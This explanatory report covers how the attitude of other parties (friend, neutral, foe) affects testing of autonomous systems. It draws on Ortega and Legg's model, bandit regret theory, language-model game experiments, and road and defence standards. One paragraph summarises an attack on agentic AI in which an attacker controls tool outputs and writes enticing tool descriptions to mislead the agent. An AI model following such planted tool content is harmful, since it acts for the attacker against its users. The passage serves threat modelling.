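The first term is the agent's expected payoff. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The second and third terms therefore penalise departures from habit, and α and β set how readily the agent and the environment, respectively, can depart from it. The agent maximises J, with α positive.

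The environment is friendly if β is positive, because it then maximises J as the agent does, and adversarial if β is negative, because it then minimises J. In the adversarial case the third term adds to J, so the environment is still penalised for departing from its habitual behaviour. The size of β sets how strongly the environment reacts. When β is near zero, the penalty for even a small departure is too large, so the environment keeps to its habitual behaviour and is neutral.

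For a fixed strategy of the agent, the environment's best response is

P(z) = Q(z) e^(βU(z)) / N

where U(z) is the agent's expected payoff if the environment chooses *z*, and N makes the probabilities add up to 1. A friendly environment chooses more often what suits the agent, and an adversarial one chooses it less often.

### Ortega and Legg's experiments

The first experiment used four "bandits", named after slot machines, each with two arms. In every round the bandit secretly placed a reward behind one arm, and the agent got it by pulling that arm. All four had a habit of choosing arm 1 in 40% of rounds and arm 2 in 60%. Ortega and Legg compared an agent that chose by 1,000 coin flips with one that pulled arm 1 500 times and then arm 2 500 times. The formula above gives these average rewards per pull:

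| Bandit | β | Coin flips | Arm 1 throughout | Arm 2 throughout | Average of the two fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B, friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| C, adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| D, very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Both agents pull each arm about half the time, so the differences come from how predictable they are. Predictability helps with a friend, who can put the reward where the agent will look, and hurts against an enemy. An agent that always chooses by coin flip averages 0.50 with every bandit, so the worst bandit can't exploit it, but the agent can't use its average reward to tell the worst bandit from the best.

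The second experiment had four arms with variable payoffs. The average payoff rose from −0.2 on the first arm to 0.2 on the last, while the standard deviation fell from 2 to 1. With an indifferent bandit, the agent did best by mostly pulling the arm with the highest average. An adversarial bandit reduced the payoff of whichever arm the agent preferred, so the agent had to mix its choices.

With a friendly bandit, the agent settled on a single arm, but as β increased, the best choice moved to arms with a lower average and a wider spread. A wider spread makes the payoff easier for the bandit to shift, so a friendly bandit can improve it more. Likewise, the harbour route that depends most on the pilot's help might be a poor choice on an ordinary day but the best one when the pilot is keen to assist.

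In the third experiment, an agent chose straight lines to divide 25 points into two classes, and the environment chose the correct labels. When the agent's strategy was fixed, a slightly adversarial environment (β = −0.1) changed labels near the agent's dividing line. A more adversarial one (β = −1) flipped the labels, which produced nearly the largest possible error. When the agent could react, it did significantly better by slightly randomising its choice of line. With a friendly environment, both sides made less random choices and agreed on nearly all the points.

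These experiments show that the best strategy depends on the other side's attitude even in very small problems. Ortega and Legg set β themselves and calculated the results, so the experiments don't show how well anyone could recover β from a real skipper's behaviour. Each game has only one round, and Ortega and Legg leave games with a sequence of moves to later work.

They do suggest how to detect a reactive environment. If the environment responds only to the agent's visible action, knowing the agent's strategy as well should not help predict the response. The port could choose its boat's route at random for one month and follow a published rota for the next, then compare days with the same route and similar traffic. Suppose another vessel blocks the northern route on 10% of the days the boat takes it in the random month, and on 60% of such days in the rota month. The most likely explanation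 is that the other vessel's skipper has read the rota.

The definition has no separate term for the environment's own goals, and it doesn't require a decision-maker. Ortega and Legg note that a designer may treat an environment as adversarial when it is only unfamiliar, for instance by assuming that the real world differs from a simulator in a harmful way. An engineer can sensibly plan for the wind as if it were an enemy, even though the wind can't learn the work schedule and exploit it.

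### Where the three definitions disagree

In the table, "by goals" means classified by whether the other decision-maker wants the task to succeed or fail, and "by response" means classified by Ortega and Legg's definition.

| Case | By affiliation | By goals | By response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot boat stops across the channel to drop off a pilot | Friend | Friendly | Neutral |
| A rude driver cuts in front of a driverless taxi | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral, or adversarial if he counts on the taxi to brake |
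| A competitor wants the same berth | Neutral | Neutral, though the interests conflict | Adversarial if he uses the boat's schedule to arrive first |
| A prankster steps in front of a delivery robot | Neutral | Against the robot moving, indifferent to the delivery | Adversarial |
| An enemy warship jams satellite signals to stop a missile, and the inspection boat loses its position | Hostile | Neutral | Neutral |
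| An enemy gives the boat good advice in order to mislead it later | Hostile, or assumed friend if nobody knows | Adversarial | Friendly at first, then adversarial |

The pilot boat may cause the inspection boat to lose more patrols than a hostile skipper does, but that harm doesn't make the pilot boat an adversary. The remedy is also different, since a radio call will probably get it to move.

The rude driver is harder to classify. If he cuts in front of everybody, he is part of the ordinary traffic, and trials will show roughly how often drivers like him appear. If he does it because he has noticed that driverless taxis always brake, he is exploiting their strategy, though he wishes them no harm. He would then behave differently if the maker reprogrammed the taxis to brake less readily, and the old trials would misrepresent the new traffic. Describing him only as "neutral" omits this dependence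 on how the taxis drive.

The prankster wants to see the robot stop. He would not step out if the robot were going to stop there anyway, so by the test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* he intends the stop. But he would still step out if the parcel were certain to arrive late, so he does not intend the delay. He opposes one of the robot's actions but is indifferent to its task. He may also lose interest after a few minutes, unlike a thief who stops the robot to take the parcel.

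By the same test, the warship does not intend its jamming to affect the inspection boat. It would go on jamming even if the boat were certain to lose its signal for some other reason, but it might stop if the missile were certain to miss. The boat can handle the loss of signal much as it would handle interference from a solar storm, while the missile's designers have to expect the jamming to change when they change the missile.

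No definition is best for every purpose, but in a test description it is most useful to base the words "friendly", "neutral" and "adversarial" on goals, because goals help predict what a decision-maker will do in situations that the trials did not include. The deceptive enemy is the clearest example, since both his apparent affiliation and his responses so far lead to the wrong prediction. But goals are the hardest of the three to observe, so a useful description gives the evidence for the label and records separately whether the decision-maker reacts to the system's strategy.

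### Whether three classes are enough

Ortega and Legg's β can take any value, and they show that an agent that doesn't distinguish finely between degrees of attitude will choose worse strategies, even when the other decision-makers are friendly. But β combines attitude with knowledge, and a tester needs to keep the two separate. Ortega and Legg show that β can be read as controlling how much information the environment uses to choose its strategy. A skipper who hates the inspection boat but knows nothing about its routes therefore has a β near zero, and so does one who knows the routes by heart but doesn't care, though the first becomes dangerous if somebody leaks the patrol schedule.

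The port should therefore describe what a decision-maker wants, knows and can do. A description such as "adversarial, has the schedule, owns one slow boat" is more informative than any rating from friendly to adversarial.

Attitude also depends on the task. A marina owner may be glad that the inspection boat reports loose buoys but object to it photographing his moorings, which makes him friendly to one task and adversarial to another, perhaps on the same patrol. An organisation can also be divided, if its managers have agreed to cooperate but its crews resent the extra work.

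Neutral is the class most likely to hide differences between decision-makers. It covers the skipper who ignores the boat, the competitor for the berth and the driver who exploits a cautious taxi. US doctrine has moved towards a category for rivals. According to The Lightning Press' *Range of Military Operations*, the June 2022 edition of the joint doctrine on operations sorts strategic relationships into cooperation, competition below armed conflict, and armed conflict. "Competition" would suit the rival for the berth better than "neutral" does, but this scheme has no class for someone who is indifferent.

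Sorting decision-makers into friendly, neutral and adversarial is enough at first if the description also states any conflict of interest, what the decision-maker knows and can do, and the task the label applies to.

### Changes of attitude during a mission

A decision-maker's attitude can change while the system is operating. Suppose the inspection boat cuts across the same pleasure craft three times in one morning, and the craft's owner gets annoyed and starts blocking the boat. A stochastic game can represent this by including the owner's mood in the state and making the probability that it changes depend on the boat's actions. A trial in which each skipper meets the boat only once would not show this effect of repeated encounters.

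The deceptive enemy's behaviour changes while his goal stays the same. This makes him difficult to detect from a record of past behaviour. Suppose a stranger on the radio has given the inspection boat 20 pieces of advice, all of them good. A real friend gives good advice 98% of the time and makes honest mistakes otherwise, and a patient deceiver gives only good advice until the moment he has chosen. If the chance of a deceiver was 5% at the start, it is now

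0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.98²⁰) ≈ 7.3%.

The perfect record of 20 good pieces of advice has made deception slightly more likely, because real friends are occasionally wrong. It would practically rule out a careless enemy whose advice is bad half the time, since his chance of achieving that record is about one in a million.

Ortega and Legg say that their model could help an agent learn an environment's attitude from past interactions, but only with further assumptions, such as a stationary environment. A deceiver violates that assumption on purpose. Better evidence comes from asking what the other decision-maker stands to gain, or from checking their advice against an independent source before acting on it. A description of the conditions should also include the date each attitude was last assessed and the events that might change it.

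### What "unknown" should mean

"Friendly", "neutral" and "adversarial" describe the other decision-maker, while "unknown" describes what the observer knows about it. The military identities include both kinds of label. "Assumed friend" and "suspect" are less certain versions of "friend" and "hostile", though there is no "assumed neutral". The Department of Defense also distinguishes "unknown", for a track that somebody has evaluated but not identified, from "pending", for one that has not yet gone through identification. This distinction is worth keeping in test reports, because an unchecked vessel may need only a look through binoculars, while one that has resisted identification may be hiding something.

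Treating an unknown vessel as neutral can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the inspection boat completes 99% of patrols when it meets a friendly vessel, 95% when it meets a neutral one and 20% when it meets an adversarial one. A port that records every unknown vessel as neutral expects 95%. If one in ten is actually adversarial and the others are neutral, the rate is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5%.

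If the port doesn't know the proportions, it can only say that the rate lies between 20% and 99%. Even a good estimate of one in ten may become inaccurate, because a hostile skipper who learns that the boat trusts unidentified vessels has a reason to switch off his transponder.

A test report also has to state who lacked information about which vessels were hostile. During trials with a hired opponent, the testers know which vessel is acting as an enemy, but the boat's software may not have that information. If the software received a list of hostile vessels beforehand, the trials measured how well the boat avoids a known enemy, not whether it can recognise one. On an ordinary patrol, it will have to recognise opponents that are not on any list.

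## How the attitude of others changes what a test shows

The same behaviour can succeed every time with a friend, half the time in neutral surroundings and never against a foe. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) showed this with a small game in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test environments for programs that learn by trial and error. The colleagues included Ortega and Legg, who published *Modeling Friends and Foes* a year later.

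### The two-box game

In each round, the agent enters a room and opens one of two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In one room, a friend has used the agent's past choices to try to predict which box it will open, and has put the reward there. In another, a foe makes the same kind of prediction but puts the reward in the box the agent is less likely to open. In a third, neutral room, the reward's position is random.

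Suppose the reward counts as 1, the neutral room favours neither box, and the friend and foe know the agent's rule perfectly, although they can't foresee how a coin will land. The average rewards per round are then:

| Agent's rule | Friend | Neutral | Foe | Average of the three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the same box | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Use the best rule for each room | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

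A report that gave only the average over the three rooms would make the top two rules look equally good. It would not show that an agent with a fixed choice loses every round to the foe.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, separately in each room for a million steps. They repeated this with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results somewhat overstate how well the programs usually do. Both programs settled on the best behaviour in the friend's room in most runs. A2C also learned to choose at random in the foe's room, and did almost as well as possible in all three rooms.

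Instead of choosing at random between left and right in the foe's room, Rainbow walked into a wall and stayed there until its exploration setting, which makes it take a random action now and then, moved it sideways. This worked reasonably well while exploration was frequent. By the end of training, only 1% of its actions were random, so it made a random sideways move about once in 200 steps, but a round lasted at most 100 steps. A tester who measured Rainbow early in training would have found that it coped with the foe, but that result would have depended on a setting that developers often reduce or switch off before release.

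### Language models and other players' intentions

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) reran the game with four language models, none of them now current. The models saw the room drawn in text characters, and the prompt did not explain the rewards or mention a friend or foe. Out of a maximum of about 40 points, GPT-4.1-mini scored 22, Qwen3-235B-Instruct 28, GPT-5-mini 32 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking 38. If the reward was worth 50 points, as in the original game, and a model took four steps to reach a box, losing one point per step, it gained 46 points with the right box and lost 4 with the wrong one. The scores would then mean that the models chose correctly about 53%, 63%, 73% and 85% of the time, respectively.

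These scores are weak evidence about how the models handle a foe. They pool the three rooms, and each model was given only its last four steps, too few to tell from past rounds whether somebody was helping or obstructing it. Two of the models also scored above 67%, the best possible score against perfect predictors when all rooms are equally common. Probably either the foe was easier to beat than a perfect predictor, or the mix of rooms was easier than an equal mix.

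Repeated games give a model more chance to judge the other player. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after any round, which the prompt stated, and ran for at most 30 rounds.

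When a match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 88%. When the chance was 75%, Gemini cooperated in 2% and GPT-4o mini in 96%. Strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase of the tournament, and in these short matches GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third of five phases.

Gemini's change makes sense if the goal is to score points. Against an opponent who plays tit-for-tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move), always cooperating earns about 29 points on average in the long matches, and always defecting earns about 14. In the short matches, always cooperating earns 4 and always defecting earns 5.3. In a test with only long matches, the two models would have looked nearly alike, and the results would not have shown that only one of them adapted to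 the conditions. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between the models.

A single defection by the other player can also change the result. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once, even if that player cooperated from then on. A tester whose simulated partner never defects would record GPT-4 as a reliable cooperator. The survey also reports that models coordinated better when the prompt made them predict the other player's move before choosing their own.

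*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested adaptation by switching the opponent's strategy mid-game. The models detected the switch within a few rounds but adapted more slowly than people did.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested every model against the same thirteen preprogrammed strategies, which ranged from always cooperating to always defecting. This makes the comparison between models fair. But an opponent with a fixed strategy cannot search for a model's weaknesses, so the results don't show how the model would do against an opponent who learns.

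### What 300 trials without a failure establish

Suppose the harbour boat completes 300 trial patrols without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at *p* ≈ 0.01, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, provided real patrols resemble the trials.

Now suppose the boat's software has a fault. The boat loses its position whenever another vessel passes close behind it while it is reversing away from a quay, which happens by chance in 0.1% of patrols. The probability that 300 trials miss the fault is

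0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

The port would need about 3,000 patrols for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

The port can accept this fault when other skippers are neutral, because pleasure craft trigger it only about once in a thousand patrols, well within the 1% bound. But a hostile skipper who knows about the fault can wait near a quay and trigger it on every patrol.

Even a skipper who starts with no knowledge may find the fault. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of encounter, one of which makes the boat fail, and the skipper tries a different one on each patrol. He will find it after about 500 patrols on average and can then repeat it. Over 2,000 patrols, he would cause about 1,500 failures, compared with about 2 from neutral traffic.

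He need not be there often to dominate the failure rate. If a skipper who knows the fault is on the water for 2% of patrols, and traffic is neutral otherwise, the rate is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 2.1%,

which is twice the upper bound from the trials. Nearly all of the failures come from the 2% of patrols on which he is present.

Friendly vessels can cause the opposite problem by hiding the fault. If the only other vessel in the trials is the pilot boat, and its procedure is to keep clear of anything reversing, no number of trials will reveal the fault, and the port will discover it when it lets in other traffic.

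Trials with a hired opponent bound a different quantity, the opponent's success rate. If a skipper makes 300 independent attempts to stop the boat and all fail, the 95% upper bound on that rate is again about 1%. The bound applies only to attempts of the kind he made, so it does not cover a skipper with a better idea or a faster boat. More random trials cannot cover such a skipper either, because they measure how common a dangerous condition is, and an opponent needs only one that he can create.

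### Regret

The mathematics of repeated choices gives a more general account of what an opponent can take away. These choices are usually modelled as a bandit problem. In each round, a gambler chooses one arm of a bandit like those in Ortega and Legg's experiments and sees only what that arm pays. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) explain in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that the gambler must balance using arms that have paid well so far with trying others that may be better.

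Regret measures how well the gambler does this. It is the total the best single arm would have paid, minus the total the gambler received. If one arm would have paid 60 over 100 rounds and the gambler got 52, the regret is 8. Regret is "sublinear" if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*. The average regret per round then shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the gambler does as well per round as somebody who knew the best arm from the start.

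If each arm's rewards are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of *T*. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) credit this result to Lai and Robbins, who also proved that no strategy can do better in the long run. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer and colleagues make no assumptions about how the rewards are generated, let an adversary fix them in advance, and show that regret then grows like the square root of *T*.

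Their algorithm, Exp3, chooses arms at random and raises an arm's probability when that arm gives a reward. It keeps some chance of trying every arm, in case one that did badly at first does well later. It also divides each reward by the probability of having chosen that arm, to make up for how seldom it tries the unlikely ones. Because the choices are random, an adversary who knows the algorithm still can't tell which arm comes next.

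With two arms and payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected regret of Exp3 is at most about 3.1√*T* if the gambler sets it up for the right number of rounds. This bound is 310 for 10,000 rounds, or about 3% of the maximum possible winnings, and 3,100 for a million rounds, or about 0.3%. The natural logarithm of *T* rises only from 9.2 to 13.8 between 10,000 and a million rounds.

Auer and colleagues point out that the difference between the logarithm and the square root comes from how the two results treat *T*, not from the presence of an adversary. The logarithmic result fixes the arms and then lets *T* grow. The square-root result has to hold for every *T*, even when the arms are chosen to be hard for that particular *T*, and purely random arms can be that hard. For example, suppose there are 10,000 rounds and two arms that pay 1 at random, one in 50% of rounds and the other in 51%. Even if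 the gambler plays each arm in half of the rounds, the measured difference has a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the true difference. A gambler who settles on the wrong arm loses 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, which is √10,000.

An agent can also have low regret and still get poor results. If a foe spreads the rewards evenly between the two boxes, an agent that flips a coin misses about half of them, but it has almost no regret because always choosing the same box would also have won only half.

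### An opponent who remembers

Regret has a further weakness when others react to what the agent does. If an agent in the friend's room chooses boxes by flipping a coin, the friend can't predict its choices. Each box ends up with about half of the rewards, the agent collects about half, and its regret is close to zero. But if the agent had always opened box 1, the friend would have put every reward there. Ordinary regret doesn't capture this because it calculates what a fixed choice would have earned as if the friend's behaviour had stayed the same.

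Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) therefore define policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. It is the agent's loss minus the loss it would have had if it had made the best fixed choice from the beginning and others had reacted to that choice. The agent that flips coins in the friend's room has a policy regret of about *T*/2.

They prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adaptive adversary with unlimited memory. The proof is short enough to retell in the harbour. The boat has a northern and a southern route, and on the first day its software must choose one of them with a probability of at least one half. Say this is the northern route. A hostile skipper decides that if the boat goes north on the first day, he will block it on every later day, whichever route it takes. If it goes south on the first day, he will leave it alone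 for ever. Over 300 days, the boat loses on average at least

½ × 299 ≈ 150 patrols,

while a boat that always went south would lose none. Its ordinary regret is zero, since on each bad day the other route was blocked as well.

A 300-day trial would record 300 successes if it happened to start in the south, and 299 failures if it started in the north. Either way, it contains only one independent observation, the skipper's reaction to the first day. To learn more, the port needs many short trials with skippers who have not met the boat before, and some long ones to see whether grudges build up.

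The theorem proves only that for every algorithm there is some opponent who can do this, not that real opponents are like him. Arora and colleagues show that the situation improves greatly if the opponent's memory is limited. An *m*-memory-bounded opponent reacts only to the current action and the *m* before it. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) ranks opponents on the same scale, from zero memory for those who ignore the agent's past to infinite memory for fully adaptive ones.

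The remedy is to keep each choice long enough for the opponent to forget the previous one. Suppose the skipper remembers only yesterday's route. If the boat keeps to one route for a week at a time, he may still react to the old route on the first day, but on the other six he reacts only to the new one. The software treats the week as a single round and learns from its average result. Arora and colleagues use this method to convert an algorithm whose regret grows like √*T* into one whose policy regret grows like *T*^(2/3). Leaving out constants, the policy regret after a million rounds is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for ordinary regret and up to a million for policy regret against the skipper with unlimited memory.

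### Learning with a label or a model of the opponent

Exp3 makes no use of information about who the other player is. Michael Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning, from 2001, starts from a label. Q-learning is a standard method in which a program keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each state. Littman's version keeps a value Q(s, a₁, a₂) for each combination of its own action and the other player's, and somebody tells it beforehand whether that player is a friend or a foe. It then calculates the value of a state in one of two ways:

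- for a friend, V(s) = max Q(s, a₁, a₂), over all a₁ and a₂;
- for a foe, V(s) = max over π of [min over a₂ of Σ π(a₁) Q(s, a₁, a₂)], summed over all a₁, where π is a set of probabilities for the program's own actions.

The program assumes that it and a friend will pick the best combination of actions, but with a foe it picks the action probabilities that do best against the most damaging reply. In the two-box game, this gives a value of 1 for the friend's room and 0.5 for the foe's room, where the best strategy is a coin flip.

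The method depends on the label being right. A program that mistakes the foe for a friend and sticks to one box gets 0 instead of 0.5, and one that mistakes the friend for a foe gets 0.5 instead of 1. Both mistakes lower the score by 0.5 here, but they would not be equally serious in the harbour, where trusting a saboteur may lose the boat and distrusting the pilot only wastes time.

In *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018) instead let the program build a model of the opponent. They describe players by depth of reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other side, a level-1 player assumes the other is level 0, and a level-2 player assumes the other is level 1.

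The test used a version of the two-box game with only the foe, in which choosing the correct box gains 50 and choosing the wrong one loses 50. Plain Q-learning, which treats the foe as part of the environment, lost. A level-1 learner that gave more weight to the foe's recent moves averaged about 0, the same as choosing at random. A level-2 learner had a net gain, although the foe's reasoning did not quite match the learner's model.

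The agent can profit because this foe is himself predictable. He keeps a running estimate of how often the agent opens each box, and puts the reward in the box with the lower estimate. Suppose he starts at 50% for each box, and after each round gives 80% weight to his old estimate and 20% to the agent's latest choice. When the agent opens box 1, his estimate for that box rises to 60%, so the next reward goes into box 2. If the agent then opens box 2, his estimate for box 1 falls to 48%, so the next reward goes into box 1. An agent that alternates between the boxes therefore finds every reward from the second round on.

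The same agent would find nothing against an opponent who had noticed the alternation. So a good score against one simulated opponent shows that the system can beat that opponent's way of thinking, and a test report should describe that way of thinking along with the score.

Another experiment by Gallego and colleagues shows that a system's own abilities can determine how others treat it. They paired learners with a tit-for-tat player in the prisoner's dilemma. A learner with no memory of earlier moves never learned to cooperate, so the tit-for-tat player kept defecting. A learner that remembered the last move learned to cooperate, and the tit-for-tat player cooperated in return. The tit-for-tat player followed the same rule in both cases, so a record of how it treated one system would have been a poor guide to how it would treat another.

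### Whether worst-case assumptions are too pessimistic

Preparing for the worst reduces performance in easier cases. Flipping a coin earns half of what a fixed choice earns with a friend, and half of what alternation earns against the simple foe. A harbour boat that treated every pleasure craft as a saboteur would keep so far away from them that it would complete few patrols in July. If one allows the opponent unlimited memory and freedom, the theorem of Arora and colleagues rules out any useful guarantee, so preparing for such an opponent seems pointless.

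Software can prepare for an adversary and still avoid part of the extra regret that such preparation causes when there is none. *The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) gives an algorithm that starts by treating the rewards as random, keeps checking whether they look random, and switches to a worst-case method if they stop doing so. Even against an adversary, its regret after *n* rounds is at most of the order of √*n* log² *n*, which is not much worse than Exp3, and it does far better when the rewards really are random.

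This works when each loss is small and there are many rounds to recover in. All of these bounds assume that the loss in any single round is limited to a fixed amount. If an opponent sinks the boat on the first day, the bounds count only one round's loss, even though the port has lost the whole boat. A low average regret therefore does little to show that the boat is safe, and the port has to ask whether anyone is able to sink it.

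That question can be answered more often than the worst-case theory suggests, because real opponents are limited in what they do. Their own goals can limit them, as in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's example of a casino owner who rigs the machines but would not set every payoff to zero, since the gamblers would leave. The way they learn can also limit them. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), which applies regret to language models, notes that players in a repeated game may be less adversarial than the worst case if they follow particular learning algorithms. Other limits include the memory bound of Arora and colleagues and the reasoning levels of Gallego and colleagues.

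For software, an important limit is what the opponent can tamper with. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) specifies an attacker who controls what an AI agent's tools return, such as search results and database records. The attack is most feasible when the agent finds third-party tools by their descriptions, because an attacker can write an attractive description. It is less feasible when the agent works in a closed environment with fixed connections.

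Such limits can be used to estimate a skipper's chance of making the boat fail. In the earlier example, one of 1,000 kinds of encounter does so. If the harbour police will stop a skipper after 20 attempts at obstruction, and he knows nothing about the software, his chance of finding the fault in time is 20/1,000 = 2%. If he knows enough to narrow the search to 50 kinds that include the right one, his chance is 20/50 = 40%. If he has a copy of the software and can rehearse in a simulator, he may succeed on his first attempt in the harbour.

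The port's description of an opponent should therefore also state how many attempts he can make and whether he can rehearse. The port can then hire a skipper with the same means and see what he can do. It can also change the opponent's means, for instance by no longer publishing the patrol schedule.

These assumptions can be wrong, and the port may not find out until somebody exceeds the assumed limits. Some assumptions are safer than others. The top speed of a rowing boat will be the same next year, but a leaked copy of the software would immediately remove the limit of 20 attempts, without any visible change in the harbour.

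## How standards and test guidance treat adversaries

Civil road standards give testers almost nowhere to record what a hostile person wants, knows and can do, but US military policy requires evidence that an autonomous weapon works against an enemy who adapts.

ISO 34503, like its British forerunner, has no attribute for the intent of other road users. The ODD lexicon from AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, has headings for weather, road surfaces, infrastructure, operational constraints, road users, roadside objects that move, and connectivity, but none for hostile intent. Such a scheme could describe a street full of football fans and a street where people are setting fire to cars in the same way, as streets with many pedestrians.

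### Three civil standards

Road-vehicle engineers divide dangers by cause, with a separate standard for each. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts, such as a radar that stops sending data. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise when every part works as built but the design is not good enough for the situation, as when a camera system misses a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity, meaning attacks on the vehicle's electronics, software and connections.

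ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep when he must be ready to take over from the car. It excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse (deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use). The misuse it covers is therefore mostly careless or mistaken rather than hostile.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, the features of a scenario that set off a hazardous reaction. They sort scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or harmless, and try to reduce the hazardous ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. (Rabe (2026) notes that the standard still lacks explicit support for machine learning needs such as managing datasets.) The remaining risk depends on how often each trigger occurs. Engineers can estimate how often low sun will be a trigger from the calendar and the road map.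 They can't estimate the frequency of a deliberate trigger this way, because anyone who has discovered it can produce it at will.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list what an attacker could damage, trace the ways of doing it, and rate each one by how feasible it is rather than how often it occurs. One rating method adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the vehicle, window of opportunity and equipment an attack needs. In the standard's annex, the example scores treat a total below 14 as high feasibility and 25 or more as very low. An attack that takes up to six months (17 points) and needs an expert (6), confidential information (7) and specialised equipment (4) scores 34, so its feasibility is very low even if the attacker has unlimited access to the vehicle.

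The port needs similar information about its hostile skipper, but the standard covers attacks on electronics. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This method would score close to zero on the same scale, since it takes seconds and requires no specialist knowledge or equipment. A security engineer could argue that it is an attack on the availability of the driving function, carried out through the sensors. Another might assign it to the safety team because nobody has touched the software, and the safety team might exclude it because the act was deliberate.

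| Event | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The radar stops working | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera | ISO 21448 |
| A driver sleeps when he should be ready to take over | ISO 21448, as foreseeable misuse |
| Somebody breaks into the car's software | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Somebody alters a stop sign so that the camera misreads it | ISO 21448 for the misreading, unclear for the deliberate act |
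| Somebody puts a cone on the bonnet | Unclear |
| Fifty people order cars to the same dead-end street | Unclear |

The last case has happened in San Francisco. In 2025 the programmer Riley Walz described how about fifty people there had each ordered a Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same time. The cars could all have been working perfectly, and no single order looked unusual.

The altered stop sign is only partly covered. A safety team that tests dirty and faded signs may well find some of the alterations that fool the camera. But it will choose its test signs according to how signs usually deteriorate, so it can miss alterations that a vandal could find by trying one after another until one works.

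The main gap left by the three standards is therefore the person who acts on purpose from outside the vehicle, using physical objects or the ordinary booking service. A careful maker will analyse such acts anyway, but a claim that a car conforms to all three standards does not by itself show that anyone has done so.

### Koopman and Fratrik's list

A more explicit treatment of hostile acts comes from Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, which lists what the validation of an autonomous vehicle should consider. They divide the human interactions that a vehicle may face into five groups:

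- commands, such as a police officer telling the vehicle to pull over or a civilian directing traffic;
- normal interactions, such as a pedestrian crossing the road;
- common rule-breaking, such as speeding or crossing far from a junction;
- abnormal interactions, for which their examples are defiant jaywalking, attacks on the vehicle and attempted carjacking;
- encounters with people who are unable to follow rules, such as children and impaired adults.

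Their separate list of objects includes "cooperative and uncooperative" vehicles.

These groups separate people who may look alike to a sensor. A child, a distracted office worker and a defiant jaywalker can all step off the kerb at the same spot. If the car stops, the jaywalker is the most likely of the three to step out again because it did.

Koopman and Fratrik also list attacks among the events a vehicle has to detect and respond to, rather than among the limits of its ODD. A maker who follows the list therefore has to decide what the car should do in a carjacking, and can't simply declare it outside the ODD. However, the entries are brief, and "Attacks on vehicle" does not specify the attacker's tools, knowledge or persistence. Koopman and Fratrik accept that any such list is unlikely to be complete, and offer theirs as a starting point for a public master list, so that validation does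 not miss issues somebody already knows about.

Attacks on driverless cars are a known issue. On the evening of 8 June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people in downtown Los Angeles set fire to at least five of Waymo's roughly 1,500 cars, and the company suspended service in the area.

That ratio is of little use to a test planner. The five fires had a common cause and happened close together, so they are closer to one observation than to five. The risk was very high for a car on that street that evening and close to zero for a car in Phoenix. Obstruction is even harder to count, because the US road safety regulator collects reports of crashes, and someone who stands in front of a car for ten minutes doesn't cause one. A planner who estimates the frequency of hostile acts from crash reports will probably underestimate it.

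### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It requires verification, validation, testing, training and tactics to give sufficient confidence that these weapons function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

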